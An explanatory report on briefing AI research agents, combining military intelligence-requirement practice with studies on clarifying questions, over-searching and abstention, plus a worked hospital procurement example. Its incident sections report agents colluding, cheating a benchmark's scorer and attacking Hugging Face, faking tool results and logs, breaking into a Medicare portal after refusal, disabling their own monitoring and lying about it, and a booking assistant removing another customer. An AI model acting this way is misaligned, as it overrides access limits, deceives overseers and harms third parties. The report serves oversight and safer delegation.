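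Claude Sonnet 4 also took more steps on average when it could ask questions, about 75 compared with 65 when it couldn't.

### Training agents to ask

Ordinary training may discourage models from asking questions, because when people rate replies one at a time, a confident answer can easily look more helpful than a request for more information. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (2024) describes a method that also factors in the next exchange, so a question gets credit for the better answer it leads to. Models trained this way did better on question answering than models trained on single replies, and could learn to be selective about when to ask.

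Later work has focused on which questions are worth asking the user. *Asking What Matters* (2026) measured how much different kinds of missing information affected success in software tasks, then based its training on the kinds that mattered. It also describes work by Sun and colleagues, who trained agents to weigh the burden on the user against task success. Both approaches resemble the Army engineer's test of whether an answer would change what he did.

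Wen and colleagues expect suitable training examples for research agents to be hard to get, because they would have to combine long investigations with well-chosen questions. An agent also has to distinguish gaps it can fill by searching, such as who owns the supplier, from gaps it can't, such as what the manager intends to do about the supplier.

### Searching past the point of usefulness

An agent may keep searching if it doesn't recognise that a question has no answer. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions asked about the future, rested on a false premise, or left out essential context, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which doesn't specify whether it means the country or the American state.

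Search raised the models' average score on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%. But it lowered their score on unanswerable questions, where the right response was to decline, express doubt or ask for clarification, from 54.7% to 47.7%. Questions with missing context were by far the hardest. The models handled 27.7% of them properly without search and 22.0% with it.

To measure the waste, Xie and colleagues gave each run a cost:

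cost = g + 0.25x + 500s,

where g is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) that the model writes, x is the number it reads and s is the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 tokens, reads 8,000 and searches three times. The cost is 1,000 + 2,000 + 1,500 = 4,500. They then divided the total cost of all runs by the number of correct responses, so if half of such runs ended correctly, each correct response would cost 9,000.

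When o4-mini was allowed up to 19 searches, its accuracy on answerable questions stopped improving after about seven, while its handling of unanswerable ones kept getting worse. OpenAI's o4-mini-deep-research cost about 38,900 per correct response, more than 221 times as much as a basic model without search. It answered more questions correctly, which might justify the cost for a valuable question, but much of the cost across the systems came from searching for answers that did not exist.

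One reason may be that people mostly write down what is known. Only 13% to 22% of the documents the models found for unanswerable questions gave any sign that the question had no answer. The models responded properly about 90% of the time or more when every relevant document gave such a sign, but less than 20% of the time when every relevant document seemed to offer an answer. The manager would have the same problem if she asked whether the founder is honest, because many pages describe what he has said and done, and probably none say that nobody can tell whether he is honest.

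Simple instructions improved the models' scores on unanswerable questions by about 11 points on average and lowered their scores on answerable ones by about two. Xie and colleagues told the models that declining was acceptable, gave them examples, or had them first consider whether the question had an answer. Planting documents that said the question had no answer added fewer than four points. The models are older, and many are small.

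### Knowing when to go back to the customer

Other tests measure whether an agent will stop before it does something it shouldn't. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of office-style tasks in simulated systems. One task in each pair is sound, and the other is the same except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead, such as a missing detail, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. To pass, an agent must do the first task and either decline the second or ask about it, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

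The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 nearly matched it. The average was 45.7%. On individual tasks, the models passed 80.6% of the sound ones but only 59.1% of those where they should have stopped. They averaged roughly 51% on pairs with a missing detail and 39% on pairs where the instruction could mean more than one action. They did best when they lacked a tool (67%) and worst when they found conflicting evidence (28%). The weakness with conflicting evidence is worrying because investigators encounter it constantly.

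In 74% of the failures where the problem appeared only during the work, a tool's reply had already revealed the problem to the agent, which went ahead anyway. Some agents cancelled a customer's flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. The agents were also no more careful with tasks that changed something than with tasks that only required a report.

In 17.8% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent did nothing harmful but did not explain that it had stopped. Liu and colleagues counted these runs as failures. Stopping without explanation does fail a customer who is waiting for a report, but it is much less serious than making an unauthorised payment.

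Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at stopping than their predecessors, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models completed more tasks but stopped less reliably. A more capable model is therefore not necessarily more careful, and users who upgrade their agent would be wise to check how reliably the new model stops. These results suggest that someone other than the agent should decide whether to take any step that is hard to undo.

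### Agents that look for hidden goals

Alignment auditing is a purer case of open-ended investigation. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on an auditing agent that investigated a model with a planted hidden goal. The agent identified the goal in 13% of its runs. When another agent pooled the findings of many separate runs, the figure rose to 42%.

The brief had to be vague because naming the hidden goal would have given away the answer. But pooling several runs more than tripled the success rate with the same brief, so vagueness cannot have been the only obstacle. A single run could follow an early idea too far, while several runs were likely to start in different places. In the later *AuditBench* tests, some tools that performed well on their own did not help the agent using them, which also suggests that the agent lacked skill.

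This suggests running the agent several times and comparing the reports when the brief is vague and there is money to do so. The extra runs are easier to justify for a safety audit than for a routine check on a supplier.

### Six days on a research question

The most demanding test gave agents research questions whose answers experts had found but not yet published. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, obtained two such questions from researchers who had submitted papers to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and access to the web and powerful computers. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

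Both papers failed, scoring 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without help, apart from a fault in the software that ran them. They read widely, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with, but they tested them on small or artificial data, gave up on them within hours, and wrote long papers about what had not worked.

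One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, one of them shortly after its own AI reviewer had rejected the paper again. An agent may abandon a difficult problem too early and also search endlessly for a fact that doesn't exist, so telling it to search more, or less, would fix one fault and probably worsen the other.

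Kirgis and colleagues had tried to prevent the early stop with a rule that no writing could begin for 48 hours. However, the rule allowed a subagent, a helper program working for the main agent, to decide that exploration had gone far enough. The collector could therefore waive its own limit, and the rule did not prevent the early stop.

They repeated one of the questions with a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and different software. This agent spent its whole budget in just over two days and again produced nothing original, although it found better data.

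### Whether the brief or the agent was at fault

The two briefs in this experiment were good by everyday standards. One was for an alarm that would warn when a certain kind of prediction model was becoming less accurate on new data. It listed the alarm's inputs and outputs, explained why existing methods raise false alarms, and set out what would make a solution worth having. The other was looser but still named three things the agent had to deliver. The agent with the more detailed brief scored lower, though two cases are far too few to show that detail did harm.

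Several facts suggest that the agents' ability was the main limit. The experts found the agents' first ideas reasonable, so the agents had probably understood the questions. AI reviewers then pointed out many of the weaknesses that the experts later found, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. The agents also broke rules that left no room for interpretation, including a nine-page limit. In the repeat run, the software repeated the agent's instructions at every turn, but most of the faults returned.

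The brief may still have contributed, because it required a paper and gave the agent no way to report failure. Kirgis and colleagues admit that this may have encouraged the papers about negative results. "Worthy of a top conference" is also a standard that researchers learn by experience, and it leaves undefined what evidence would settle the question. No customer looked at the early results either. An expert who saw the agent abandon its best idea on the first day could have told it to return to that idea.

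The reviewers may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had spent months on their own solutions. Members of the core team also disclose that they are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without people. Correcting for either bias is unlikely to raise a score of 1 to an acceptance. The larger weakness is that each question had only one brief, so nobody can measure how much of the failure came from the wording.

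UNDERSPEC-DR has the opposite design, with two versions of each brief and fairly easy tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that missing details can make an agent fail at a task it is able to do, and that supplying them is not enough if the task is too hard for it.

### The comparison that nobody has made

No published experiment appears to have compared a brief written like a priority intelligence requirement (PIR) with an ordinary one. UNDERSPEC-DR comes closest, but its complete questions are academic, such as how temperature affects a fungus, and seldom mention a decision, a deadline or the signs that would point to one answer over another. Removing the scope from these questions shows that scope matters, but not that adding a decision would help.

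A fair test would need at least three groups of agents, because a PIR-style brief contains more information than "look into this company", and any extra information might improve the result. One group could receive the ordinary request, another the same request with a page of background in plain prose, and another the same facts arranged as a decision, a question, indicators and a deadline. If the second and third groups did equally well, any improvement over the first would be due to the background information rather than the military format.

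Scoring the reports against a checklist based on the PIR would favour the agents that had seen it. The researchers would do better to give the reports to people who have to make the decision, in cases where the right choice is already known, and count how often they choose correctly. In some of the cases, the right choice should depend on a fact that no question in the brief mentions, to show whether a narrow brief makes an agent miss what it was not told to look for.

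## What AI agents in use have done with their instructions

Companies that sell research agents have learned what a good brief contains mostly by watching agents make mistakes. One of the fullest public accounts is *How we built our multi agent research system*, which Anthropic's engineers published in June 2025 about Claude's research feature.

In that system, a lead agent takes the user's question, plans the research, divides it up and gives each part to a subagent, which searches separately and reports back. So there are two kinds of brief, the user's and the lead agent's. Anthropic had little control over the user's brief, but it could rewrite the lead agent's instructions for delegating.

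### How a lead agent briefs its subagents

At first, Anthropic let the lead agent give subagents short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". According to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, one subagent then investigated the 2021 chip shortage while others duplicated each other's work on current supply chains. All of them had followed the instruction, which didn't specify which years each should cover.

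Some early faults had less to do with the wording of instructions. Anthropic's engineers, quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, describe agents that started 50 subagents for a simple query or searched the web endlessly for sources that did not exist. According to ZenML's summary, others kept going after they had found enough.

The engineers concluded that each subagent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries for its task. Anthropic's published example prompts are more detailed and ask for eight things. They line up roughly with the Army's list for a complete requirement, though the pairing is drawn here and Anthropic's engineers were not following military doctrine:

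| The Army's entry | Nearest entries in Anthropic's prompts |
|---|---|
| Who needs the result | None |
| When, including the deadline | None |
| What to look for | A single core objective; key questions |
| Where to look | Suggested starting points |
| Why it is justified | Relevant background |
| Other | Output format; source quality; which tools to use; scope boundaries |

The missing deadline probably matters little for a subagent that finishes in minutes. The scope boundaries go further than the Army's list, but they mainly keep subagents from drifting off the subject or repeating one another's work. An instruction to "cover only the supplier's ownership" limits the subject but would still allow a subagent to buy a leaked shareholder list.

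Anthropic also gave the lead agent rules on effort. A simple query should get one agent and three to ten tool calls, while complex research may need more than ten subagents. These rules limit cost, but the developer sets them and the customer may never see them.

Anthropic's main performance figure comes from its own tests, in which a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. Some of that gain must come from the extra reading, since Anthropic reports that such teams use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, against about four times for a single agent. We can't tell whether better briefs also helped, because Anthropic published no comparison of the same team with vague and detailed briefs.

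The advice has still spread to lecture slides from UT Austin, which cite Anthropic's article, call a delegation prompt a "four-field contract" and put a budget among the boundaries. They also recommend giving review work to an agent that did not make the original choices, so that its criticism does not contradict its own work. A manager could use a separate agent in the same way to judge whether the first has found enough to justify more intrusive searches, instead of leaving that judgment to the agent proposing them.

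None of this improves the user's own brief. If the manager types "look into this company", the lead agent may write ten detailed briefs, each with an objective and boundaries, on subjects it chose itself. She may be impressed by how thorough they look, but Heffter's suspicion about questions "derived" from a broad objective applies to them in full.

### Questions and plans before the search

Some commercial research agents try to improve the first brief before they start. At its launch in December 2024, Google's Deep Research drew up a research plan that the user could change or approve. OpenAI's deep research, launched two months later, usually asked a few questions first. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a separate model asked the questions and rewrote the user's request before the research model received it. Developers who used the research model directly had to build that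 step themselves.

With a fixed step like this, the agent doesn't decide whether to ask questions, which is useful because agents in experiments rarely asked unprompted. But a user with a complete brief may have to answer questions it already covers. The model that rewrites her request is also an intermediary, rather like Smigel at the State Department. It can add a missing date, but it can also change her meaning, and she may not see the new version.

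A plan is easier to check than a finished report because it is short, and the manager can correct it before any time or money goes into the search. She could see from the plan that the agent was about to research the parent company when she cared about the Polish subsidiary. She is less likely to notice that it omits a subject neither she nor the agent thought of. Plans mostly list subjects, so her approval of one shows little about which methods she would accept.

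It is harder to establish whether intelligence staffs use AI to write their own requirements, because announcements tend to describe much broader systems. In March 2025 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a contract with Scale AI for Thunderforge, a prototype meant to generate military plans and wargame them. Army staffs find their priority intelligence requirements by wargaming, so such software could end up proposing some, but the announcement doesn't show that any commander has used a requirement it proposed. That same month NATO bought a working system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, but for combining intelligence, targeting and planning, which is a different task from deciding what a collector should find out.

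### The Hugging Face break-in

The best-studied case of agents exceeding their instructions comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI can attack flawed software. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program and return a hidden code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but METR (2026) found that about 1,200 of them shared more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Of those agents, 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

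METR investigated with Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Greenblatt (2026) summarises the investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* and traces the message board to one agent that had decided it could not solve its task legitimately. Within four hours, agents on the board had found a general way to work out the flags without attacking the programs.

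The agents could have submitted those flags and finished. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the automatic scorer would fail any agent that had obviously cheated, which was not true of the version OpenAI was running. Because of this belief, they spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate. To do that, they needed to find out how the scorer worked, and this effort led to the attack on Hugging Face. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer and cared less about stealing answer keys. Some agents gave other reasons, such as looking for the solution to their own task or for credentials.

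The agents worked hard to avoid being caught breaking the rule against cheating, which suggests that putting a rule in the brief may not be enough. Albert Zomaya, a computer scientist at the University of Sydney, warned in comments published by Scimex against saying that the system had "gone rogue", because that suggests it developed a motive of its own. The evidence mostly supports him. The agents were trying to score well on the task OpenAI had given them, although that task did not include collaborating on a message board or breaking into another company.

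The task itself probably added to the pressure. METR estimated that agents could not attack 30% to 40% of the target programs in the intended way, so an agent given one of those programs had no honest way to succeed. The briefs in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment had a milder version of this fault, since they left no way to report failure. A stopping rule such as "if the intended weakness does not work, report that and stop" would have given the agent an honest alternative, if the scorer gave credit for it. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would have prevented the break-in.

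OpenAI did not rely on instructions alone. It also put the agents in separate sandboxes, closed environments meant to keep programs away from each other and from outside systems. This access restriction failed as well. The test may have been unusually hard, because OpenAI had assigned capable agents to break into software and relied on other software to contain them. A research agent that is denied access to personnel files has had much less practice at bypassing access restrictions.

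Record-keeping was more reliable. Agents altered some logs they could reach, and more than 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained tool results that the agents had deliberately faked. The investigators found the fakes they saw easy to spot, and they did not see any agent change the original source of the transcripts between 7 and 13 July. This gives some support for having separate software record what an agent does and for storing that record where the agent cannot write to it.

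Agents with much the same task differed in what they refused to do. METR's report quotes one that recognised the activity as malicious and kept away from it. Another agent helped to start the attack but later vetoed a plan to deceive people.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. Almost all of the data came from a single week, although OpenAI has said that agents were using unauthorised message boards from May. The investigators could not question the main model because OpenAI had shut it down. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a small part in the break-in, to read the transcripts, and they noticed that their AI analysts sometimes described malicious behaviour too kindly. Their account of why agents joined is good evidence about that week, but they did not examine whether better safeguards would have stopped the break-in.

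### The Medicare portal

The Medicare case is closer to an ordinary investigation. An internal OpenAI agent was assigned to research medical spending, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Early on 19 June it tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body, and failed. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service and retrieved both public and non-public data.

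Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) points out that the portal exists to give health statistics to the public. It was therefore reasonable for the agent to look there. Its error was entering parts of the service that the government had not opened. Limiting the agent's purpose would not have ruled this out, because "research medical spending" covers the closed data as well as the open data, and the closed data may well have looked more valuable.

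When the site refused access, the agent looked for another way in. A limit on method might have prevented this, if the agent had obeyed it. The first failed attempt also looks like a natural place for a stopping rule. A cautious human researcher might email the institute at that point and ask for the figures.

The portal's security or OpenAI's safeguards could have enforced a limit. But the portal had a security flaw that let the agent run commands without a private account or password, and the internal agent lacked the safeguards typically found in OpenAI's public models. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and said that its models had accessed Australian government websites during training and evaluation "in ways they were not authorised to".

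There was some dispute over what the agent had done. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that it had written files to an internal server, a claim Novaknown could not find in OpenAI's published account. But OpenAI had told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, in an email that the model created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI and the government agree that there is no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

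OpenAI learned of the breach only when it reviewed billions of past training and evaluation runs. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August and emailed Services Australia on 10 September, almost twelve weeks after the breach. Agency staff opened the email nearly 36 hours later. The Army's procedure has somebody compare each report with the task that produced it, but nobody seems to have compared this agent's actions with its task until late summer.

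### Routine instructions taken as permission

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing it. ABC News, in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), reported that the company thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

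The stated task in such a case is harmless, but the agent is wrong about what the task allows. People make this mistake too. An employee told to get a report out by five may decide she can skip the legal review. Giving a purpose is meant to allow some freedom of this kind, and a commander's intent is supposed to help subordinates act when their orders don't cover a situation. But it would not excuse a soldier who switched off his unit's radio because it distracted him from his task.

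The agents also had enough access to change the monitoring. Removing that access would have prevented such changes however the agents read their instructions, so OpenAI would not have needed to anticipate the misreading.

Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, ASD (2026), described a smaller case from the same summer as the Hugging Face attack. An AI assistant asked to book gym classes changed the booking system so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved this, and the assistant could not undo it. ASD treats the incident as an example of an agent finding a loophole that technically achieves its objective.

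The gym case matters because it happened outside a laboratory's test of hacking and is the case most like the manager's. The goal "Get me into the Tuesday class" is well specified and easy for a program to check, but it sets no limits on how the agent may achieve it, and most people would not think to add "without removing anybody else".

### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks for

OpenAI has responded to problems like these partly with written doctrine. Its Model Spec, which it last updated on 29 October 2026, publicly describes how its models should behave. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, models need "good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address" while staying faithful to human intent and oversight.

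The Spec divides authority in a way that an officer would recognise. OpenAI writes the document and sets the outer boundaries. Developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains. The rules themselves also have different strengths. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and describes three of the levels:

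| Level | Who can change the rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Only OpenAI, through the Spec | Treating side effects as real, even in a test, unless explicitly told otherwise |
| User | The user, by saying so | Controlling side effects and telling the user about them |
| Guideline | Context alone may be enough | Weak defaults |

Within these levels, the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. If a request is ambiguous, it should cover the possible meanings where it can, or ask. It should also check with the person if it expects that they would not endorse their own request after thinking about it. It may point out that they will regret sending an angry email, but it must not decide for them. The Spec warns that a model that privately works out what someone "really" wants is "substituting its own judgment".

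In the manager's case, the agent may suggest asking whether any competitors are among the supplier's owners, since that fits what she is evidently trying to do. It should not conclude that she would secretly want it to look at the founder's medical records.

Two of the new rules are directly relevant to the incidents. The root-level rule on side effects applies even if the task looks like a simulation, a training run or an evaluation. The Hugging Face and Medicare agents were both in training or evaluation when they reached real systems. Mowshowitz thinks the wording is odd, because a model should treat all the effects of its actions as real. The other rule forbids the model to get round a restriction by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Section 2.12 of Executive Order 12333 puts much the same limit on American intelligence agencies.

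The new version moved the rule on controlling side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now waive it. Mowshowitz regrets this, though he mentions that Claude Opus, the AI model he consulted, answered that the change made no practical difference, given what users could already do. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. This objection is more serious for open-ended work, where most of what a model does isn't covered by any example.

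Well before the incidents, OpenAI (2025) had published something close to a bounded requirement in the 27 October 2025 version of the Spec. Under that version, a model acting in the world should keep to an agreed "scope of autonomy", which should define the sub-goals it may pursue, the side effects that are acceptable, and when it must pause for clarification or approval. The scope should also include a time limit, after which the model stops unless somebody approves more work. A user could copy this almost unchanged into a brief.

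Good written rules did not prevent the summer's incidents, however. The main model in the Hugging Face case was internal, and the Spec covers the models in OpenAI's products, so perhaps nobody should have expected that model to comply. OpenAI also admits that even its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026).

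### Why nobody can give a failure rate

These incidents show that a stated purpose may fail to keep an agent within bounds. One clear case is enough to establish that, but published incidents cannot tell us how often such failures occur.

A useful rate would look something like

r = k / (q × m),

where k is the number of cases that reviewers found, q is the share of all cases that they managed to find, and m is the number of runs in which an agent had both an opportunity and a reason to break a limit. Suppose a company finds 20 cases and its review catches one in ten, so there were really 200. If it divides these by 2 billion runs, the rate is one in ten million, which sounds negligible. But most training runs may involve nothing more dangerous than a sum. If only 10,000 of them gave an agent a route to the internet and a task that it could not finish honestly, the rate in those runs is 2%.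 All of these figures are invented, and the second rate is 200,000 times the first.

For OpenAI's review, the public knows only that the total number of runs was in the billions. The cases are also not independent. In the Hugging Face attack, 700 agents joined after reading each other's messages, so counting them as 700 separate decisions to break a rule would be misleading, but counting them as one decision would hide the fact that other agents did not join.

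The published cases also don't represent the agents customers use. Companies look hardest at incidents that cause trouble, and the OpenAI agents in these cases were internal, some without the usual safeguards. That could make the record look worse than everyday use. But the record could also miss problems, because a customer may never find out that her agent read something it shouldn't have, and she has no security team to review its transcripts.

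According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, preferably with independent researchers. METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. A log of incidents would supply k. To get m, companies would also have to record the runs in which an agent was blocked and went back to ask. Nobody currently has much reason to report those runs.

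## A worked requirement for an AI research agent

Suppose a hospital's contract for infusion pumps, which feed drugs into a patient's vein at a set rate, comes up for renewal on 30 March. The hospital's buyer tells a research agent to "look into" the supplier, which also makes the pumps. This example and all its figures are invented. It combines the Army's way of writing requirements with limits like those in intelligence law.

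### The decision and the question

The buyer is choosing between renewing for two years and switching to another maker. She would switch only if she expected the supplier to let the hospital down, and the hospital keeps enough spare pumps to last a month. So she writes this priority question:

> At any time in the next two years, will the supplier stop supporting our pumps for more than 30 days in a row?

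A finance colleague needs two days to check the agent's report, and the buyer needs three to decide. The deadline, or LTIOV, is therefore

30 March − (2 + 3) days = 25 March.

These are calendar days. If a weekend falls in between and nobody works then, the deadline moves back to 23 March.

An agent could answer such a question as worded and still miss its purpose. Suppose the buyer also asks whether the supplier has announced that it will stop making parts. The agent could truthfully answer no, even though the supplier has quietly dropped the pump from its catalogue. To reduce this risk, the buyer states the purpose: "Patients must never be without a working pump, and we would pay somewhat more to avoid that."

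Armies add a purpose to orders for the same reason. Straight's *Commander's Intent* describes how the Prussian general von Moltke told subordinates what to do and why, but not how, so that they could respond to the unexpected. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent* calls the purpose the enduring part of a mission, because the tasks may change as the situation develops. An article in Small Wars Journal divides a commander's intent into the broader purpose, the key tasks and the desired end state.

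*Meaningful Human Command* (2026) extends this idea to uncrewed ground vehicles. The commander sets the intent and limits, and AI-enabled systems handle much of the execution. The paper illustrates the idea with an imagined mission but does not test it.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) explains why a written purpose may matter more for an AI agent than for an employee. Employees learn an organisation's purposes through training and conversation, and a manager can ask them whether they see why something matters. An AI agent has no such background, so the person delegating has to write the purpose down. But a purpose can lead an agent to overreach, so the buyer states that her limits on methods take priority over the purpose.

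### Whether the answer is worth paying for

The Army's validation test checks whether anyone needs the answer. The buyer can also estimate what the answer is worth to her. She estimates a 0.2 chance of supplier failure and expects a failure to cost $500,000, mostly for emergency rentals and retraining. Switching suppliers would cost $60,000, and for simplicity she assumes it would remove the risk.

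1. **With no inquiry.** Renewing has an expected cost of 0.2 × $500,000 = $100,000. Switching costs $60,000, so she would switch.
2. **With perfect information.** She would switch only if the supplier were going to fail, at an expected cost of 0.2 × $60,000 = $12,000. Perfect information is therefore worth $60,000 − $12,000 = $48,000, and no inquiry into this question can be worth more.
3. **With a realistic inquiry.** Suppose the inquiry gives a warning for 80% of the suppliers that will fail and, wrongly, for 10% of those that won't. The possible outcomes have these probabilities:

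| | Supplier will fail | Supplier will not fail |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 |
| No warning | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

4. **After a warning.** The chance of failure is 0.16 / 0.24, or about 67%. Renewing would have an expected cost of about $333,000, so she switches.
5. **After no warning.** The chance of failure is 0.04 / 0.76, or about 5.3%. Renewing has an expected cost of about $26,300, which is less than $60,000, so she renews.
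6. **The value of the inquiry.** Her expected cost is now 0.24 × $60,000 + 0.04 × $500,000 = $34,400. The inquiry is worth $60,000 − $34,400 = $25,600, before she pays for it.

She should switch whenever the chance of failure is above 12% ($60,000 / $500,000). If she had initially put that chance at 1%, even a warning would not have raised her estimate above 12%, and if she had put it at 50%, a clean report would not have lowered it below 12%. In either case the inquiry would be worth nothing, because she would make the same choice whatever it found. With these error rates, it has value only if her initial estimate is between about 1.7% and 38%.

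The calculation optimistically assumes that a new supplier never fails. Allowing for failure makes the inquiry more valuable because it makes switching, her fallback, more expensive. If the new supplier had a 5% chance of failing at the same cost, switching would have an expected cost of $85,000 and the inquiry would be worth $44,600.

The 80% and 10% are the weakest figures, since nobody has measured them for this kind of agent. She could try the brief on past suppliers whose outcomes she knows, much as Baum and colleagues suggest testing a draft on simulated or sandboxed runs. If the agent caught 16 of 20 past failures, the true rate could plausibly be from 56% to 94%. The agent might also have done well only because it had read news of the bankruptcies.

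Some purchases are too minor for this treatment. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a "complexity floor", below which short, low-stakes and predictable tasks skip the formalities of delegation because the formalities would take more effort than the task is worth. An order for printer paper would fall below it. But an important contract can clear the floor and still fail the buyer's test. If only one company made compatible pumps, she would have to renew the contract regardless of what the agent found.

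### Three answers and their indicators

The buyer lists three rival answers so that the agent doesn't look only for trouble, as collectors did in Iraq:

| Answer | Signs that point towards it | Signs that point away from it |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier will keep supporting the pumps | Clean audit; parts arrive on time | Any strong sign of the other two |
| The supplier will run out of money | Auditor's doubts; creditors suing over unpaid debts; a sudden change of auditor | A new loan that runs past the end of the contract |
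| The supplier will survive but stop supporting this pump | A recall; an end date for parts; slower repairs | A recent software update or regulatory approval for the model |

The second and third answers both count as failure, but the evidence for each is in different places. A company can have excellent accounts because it is dropping an old pump to sell a more profitable one. Few of these signs are strong evidence on their own. Many sound companies change auditors, for example.

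### The files, and four narrow questions

Before starting the agent, the buyer checks what the hospital already has. The safety office searched for recalls on 1 February and found none, so the agent needs to search only from that date. The old contract entitles her to the supplier's insurance certificate, so she asks for it herself. According to the delivery log, the average wait for parts has risen from six days to eleven in half a year. She gives the agent a copy of the log, because the agent could not find this information in public sources, and points out that either kind of failure could explain the delay.

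She then writes four specific information requirements:

1. In the supplier's latest accounts on its home country's company register, does the auditor doubt that the firm can keep trading for another year?
2. Between 1 March last year and 22 March this year, did any creditor sue the supplier over an unpaid debt in its home country's courts?
3. Has the regulator's database listed a recall or safety notice for our pump model since 1 February?
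4. As of 22 March, has the supplier published a date before the end of the contract after which it will stop making parts for our model?

She adds the supplier's full legal name, its registration number and the exact model number. After the UNDERSPEC-DR experiments, Wen and colleagues advised users to prioritize details like these.

A colleague can check each of the four answers against one or two documents. This is close to what Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", in which the delegator keeps splitting a task until someone can verify each part. The method works less well for the priority question itself, because nobody can verify by 30 March whether the supplier will fail next year, and the forecast could be wrong even if all four answers are correct.

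Narrow questions may also keep the agent from finding something more important. Heffter's doubt about "derived" questions applies here, because the buyer chose these four and somebody else would have chosen differently. A pump technician might have asked whether the only maker of the pump's battery is still in business. So the buyer reserves one of the agent's six hours for reading about the supplier without a set question. The agent may report anything odd it finds in that hour, but may not investigate it further. No experiment shows that one hour is the right amount, or that agents use such time well.

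### What the agent may do

The brief puts sources and methods into three groups:

- **Allowed:** the company register, court index, recall database, news reports, the supplier's public website and the copy of the delivery log.
- **Ask first:** buying a document, or contacting anyone, including the supplier.
- **Forbidden:** false identities, other people's passwords, leaked data, patient records, employees' private lives, and getting a subagent or anyone else to do any of these things.

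Agents sometimes ignore written limits, so she enforces as many as she can by restricting access. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) says it is difficult to constrain everything an agent might do and easier to constrain the resources it can reach. The agent therefore gets a copy of the delivery log but no login to the hospital's systems. It has no email account or payment card, and its browser can read pages but can't sign in to anything. Staff buy any documents she approves.

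*Bounded Agents* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which separate software tracks six ceilings that the agent cannot negotiate. They limit how many times agents pass the work on, the total damage their actions could do, irreversible effects, the sensitivity of the data, how far the work combines different domains, and computing cost. For the pump inquiry, the ceiling on irreversible effects could be zero. A subagent gets only the access that both its parent's scope and its own role allow. If the parent may read the register and the court index, and the subagent's role covers the court index and credit files, the subagent can read only the court index.

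Baum and colleagues argue that a written agenda is only a statement of intent if no mechanism makes the agent respond to it. They also argue that the person who delegates must answer for what the agent does even if she was not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions. On that view, the buyer would have to explain a harmful search even if her brief had forbidden it.

Access limits can't block gossip on the news sites the agent needs, so the buyer also uses separate software to record every page the agent opens.

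### A budget for searching and a budget for checking

The agent may spend up to $150 and six hours of running time. The buyer also limits its report to 60 sourced statements, because her colleague's two days come to 14 working hours and each statement takes about 14 minutes to check:

60 × 14 minutes = 840 minutes = 14 hours.

At $60 an hour, the checking costs $840, so the whole inquiry costs at most $990, far below the $25,600 it is worth.

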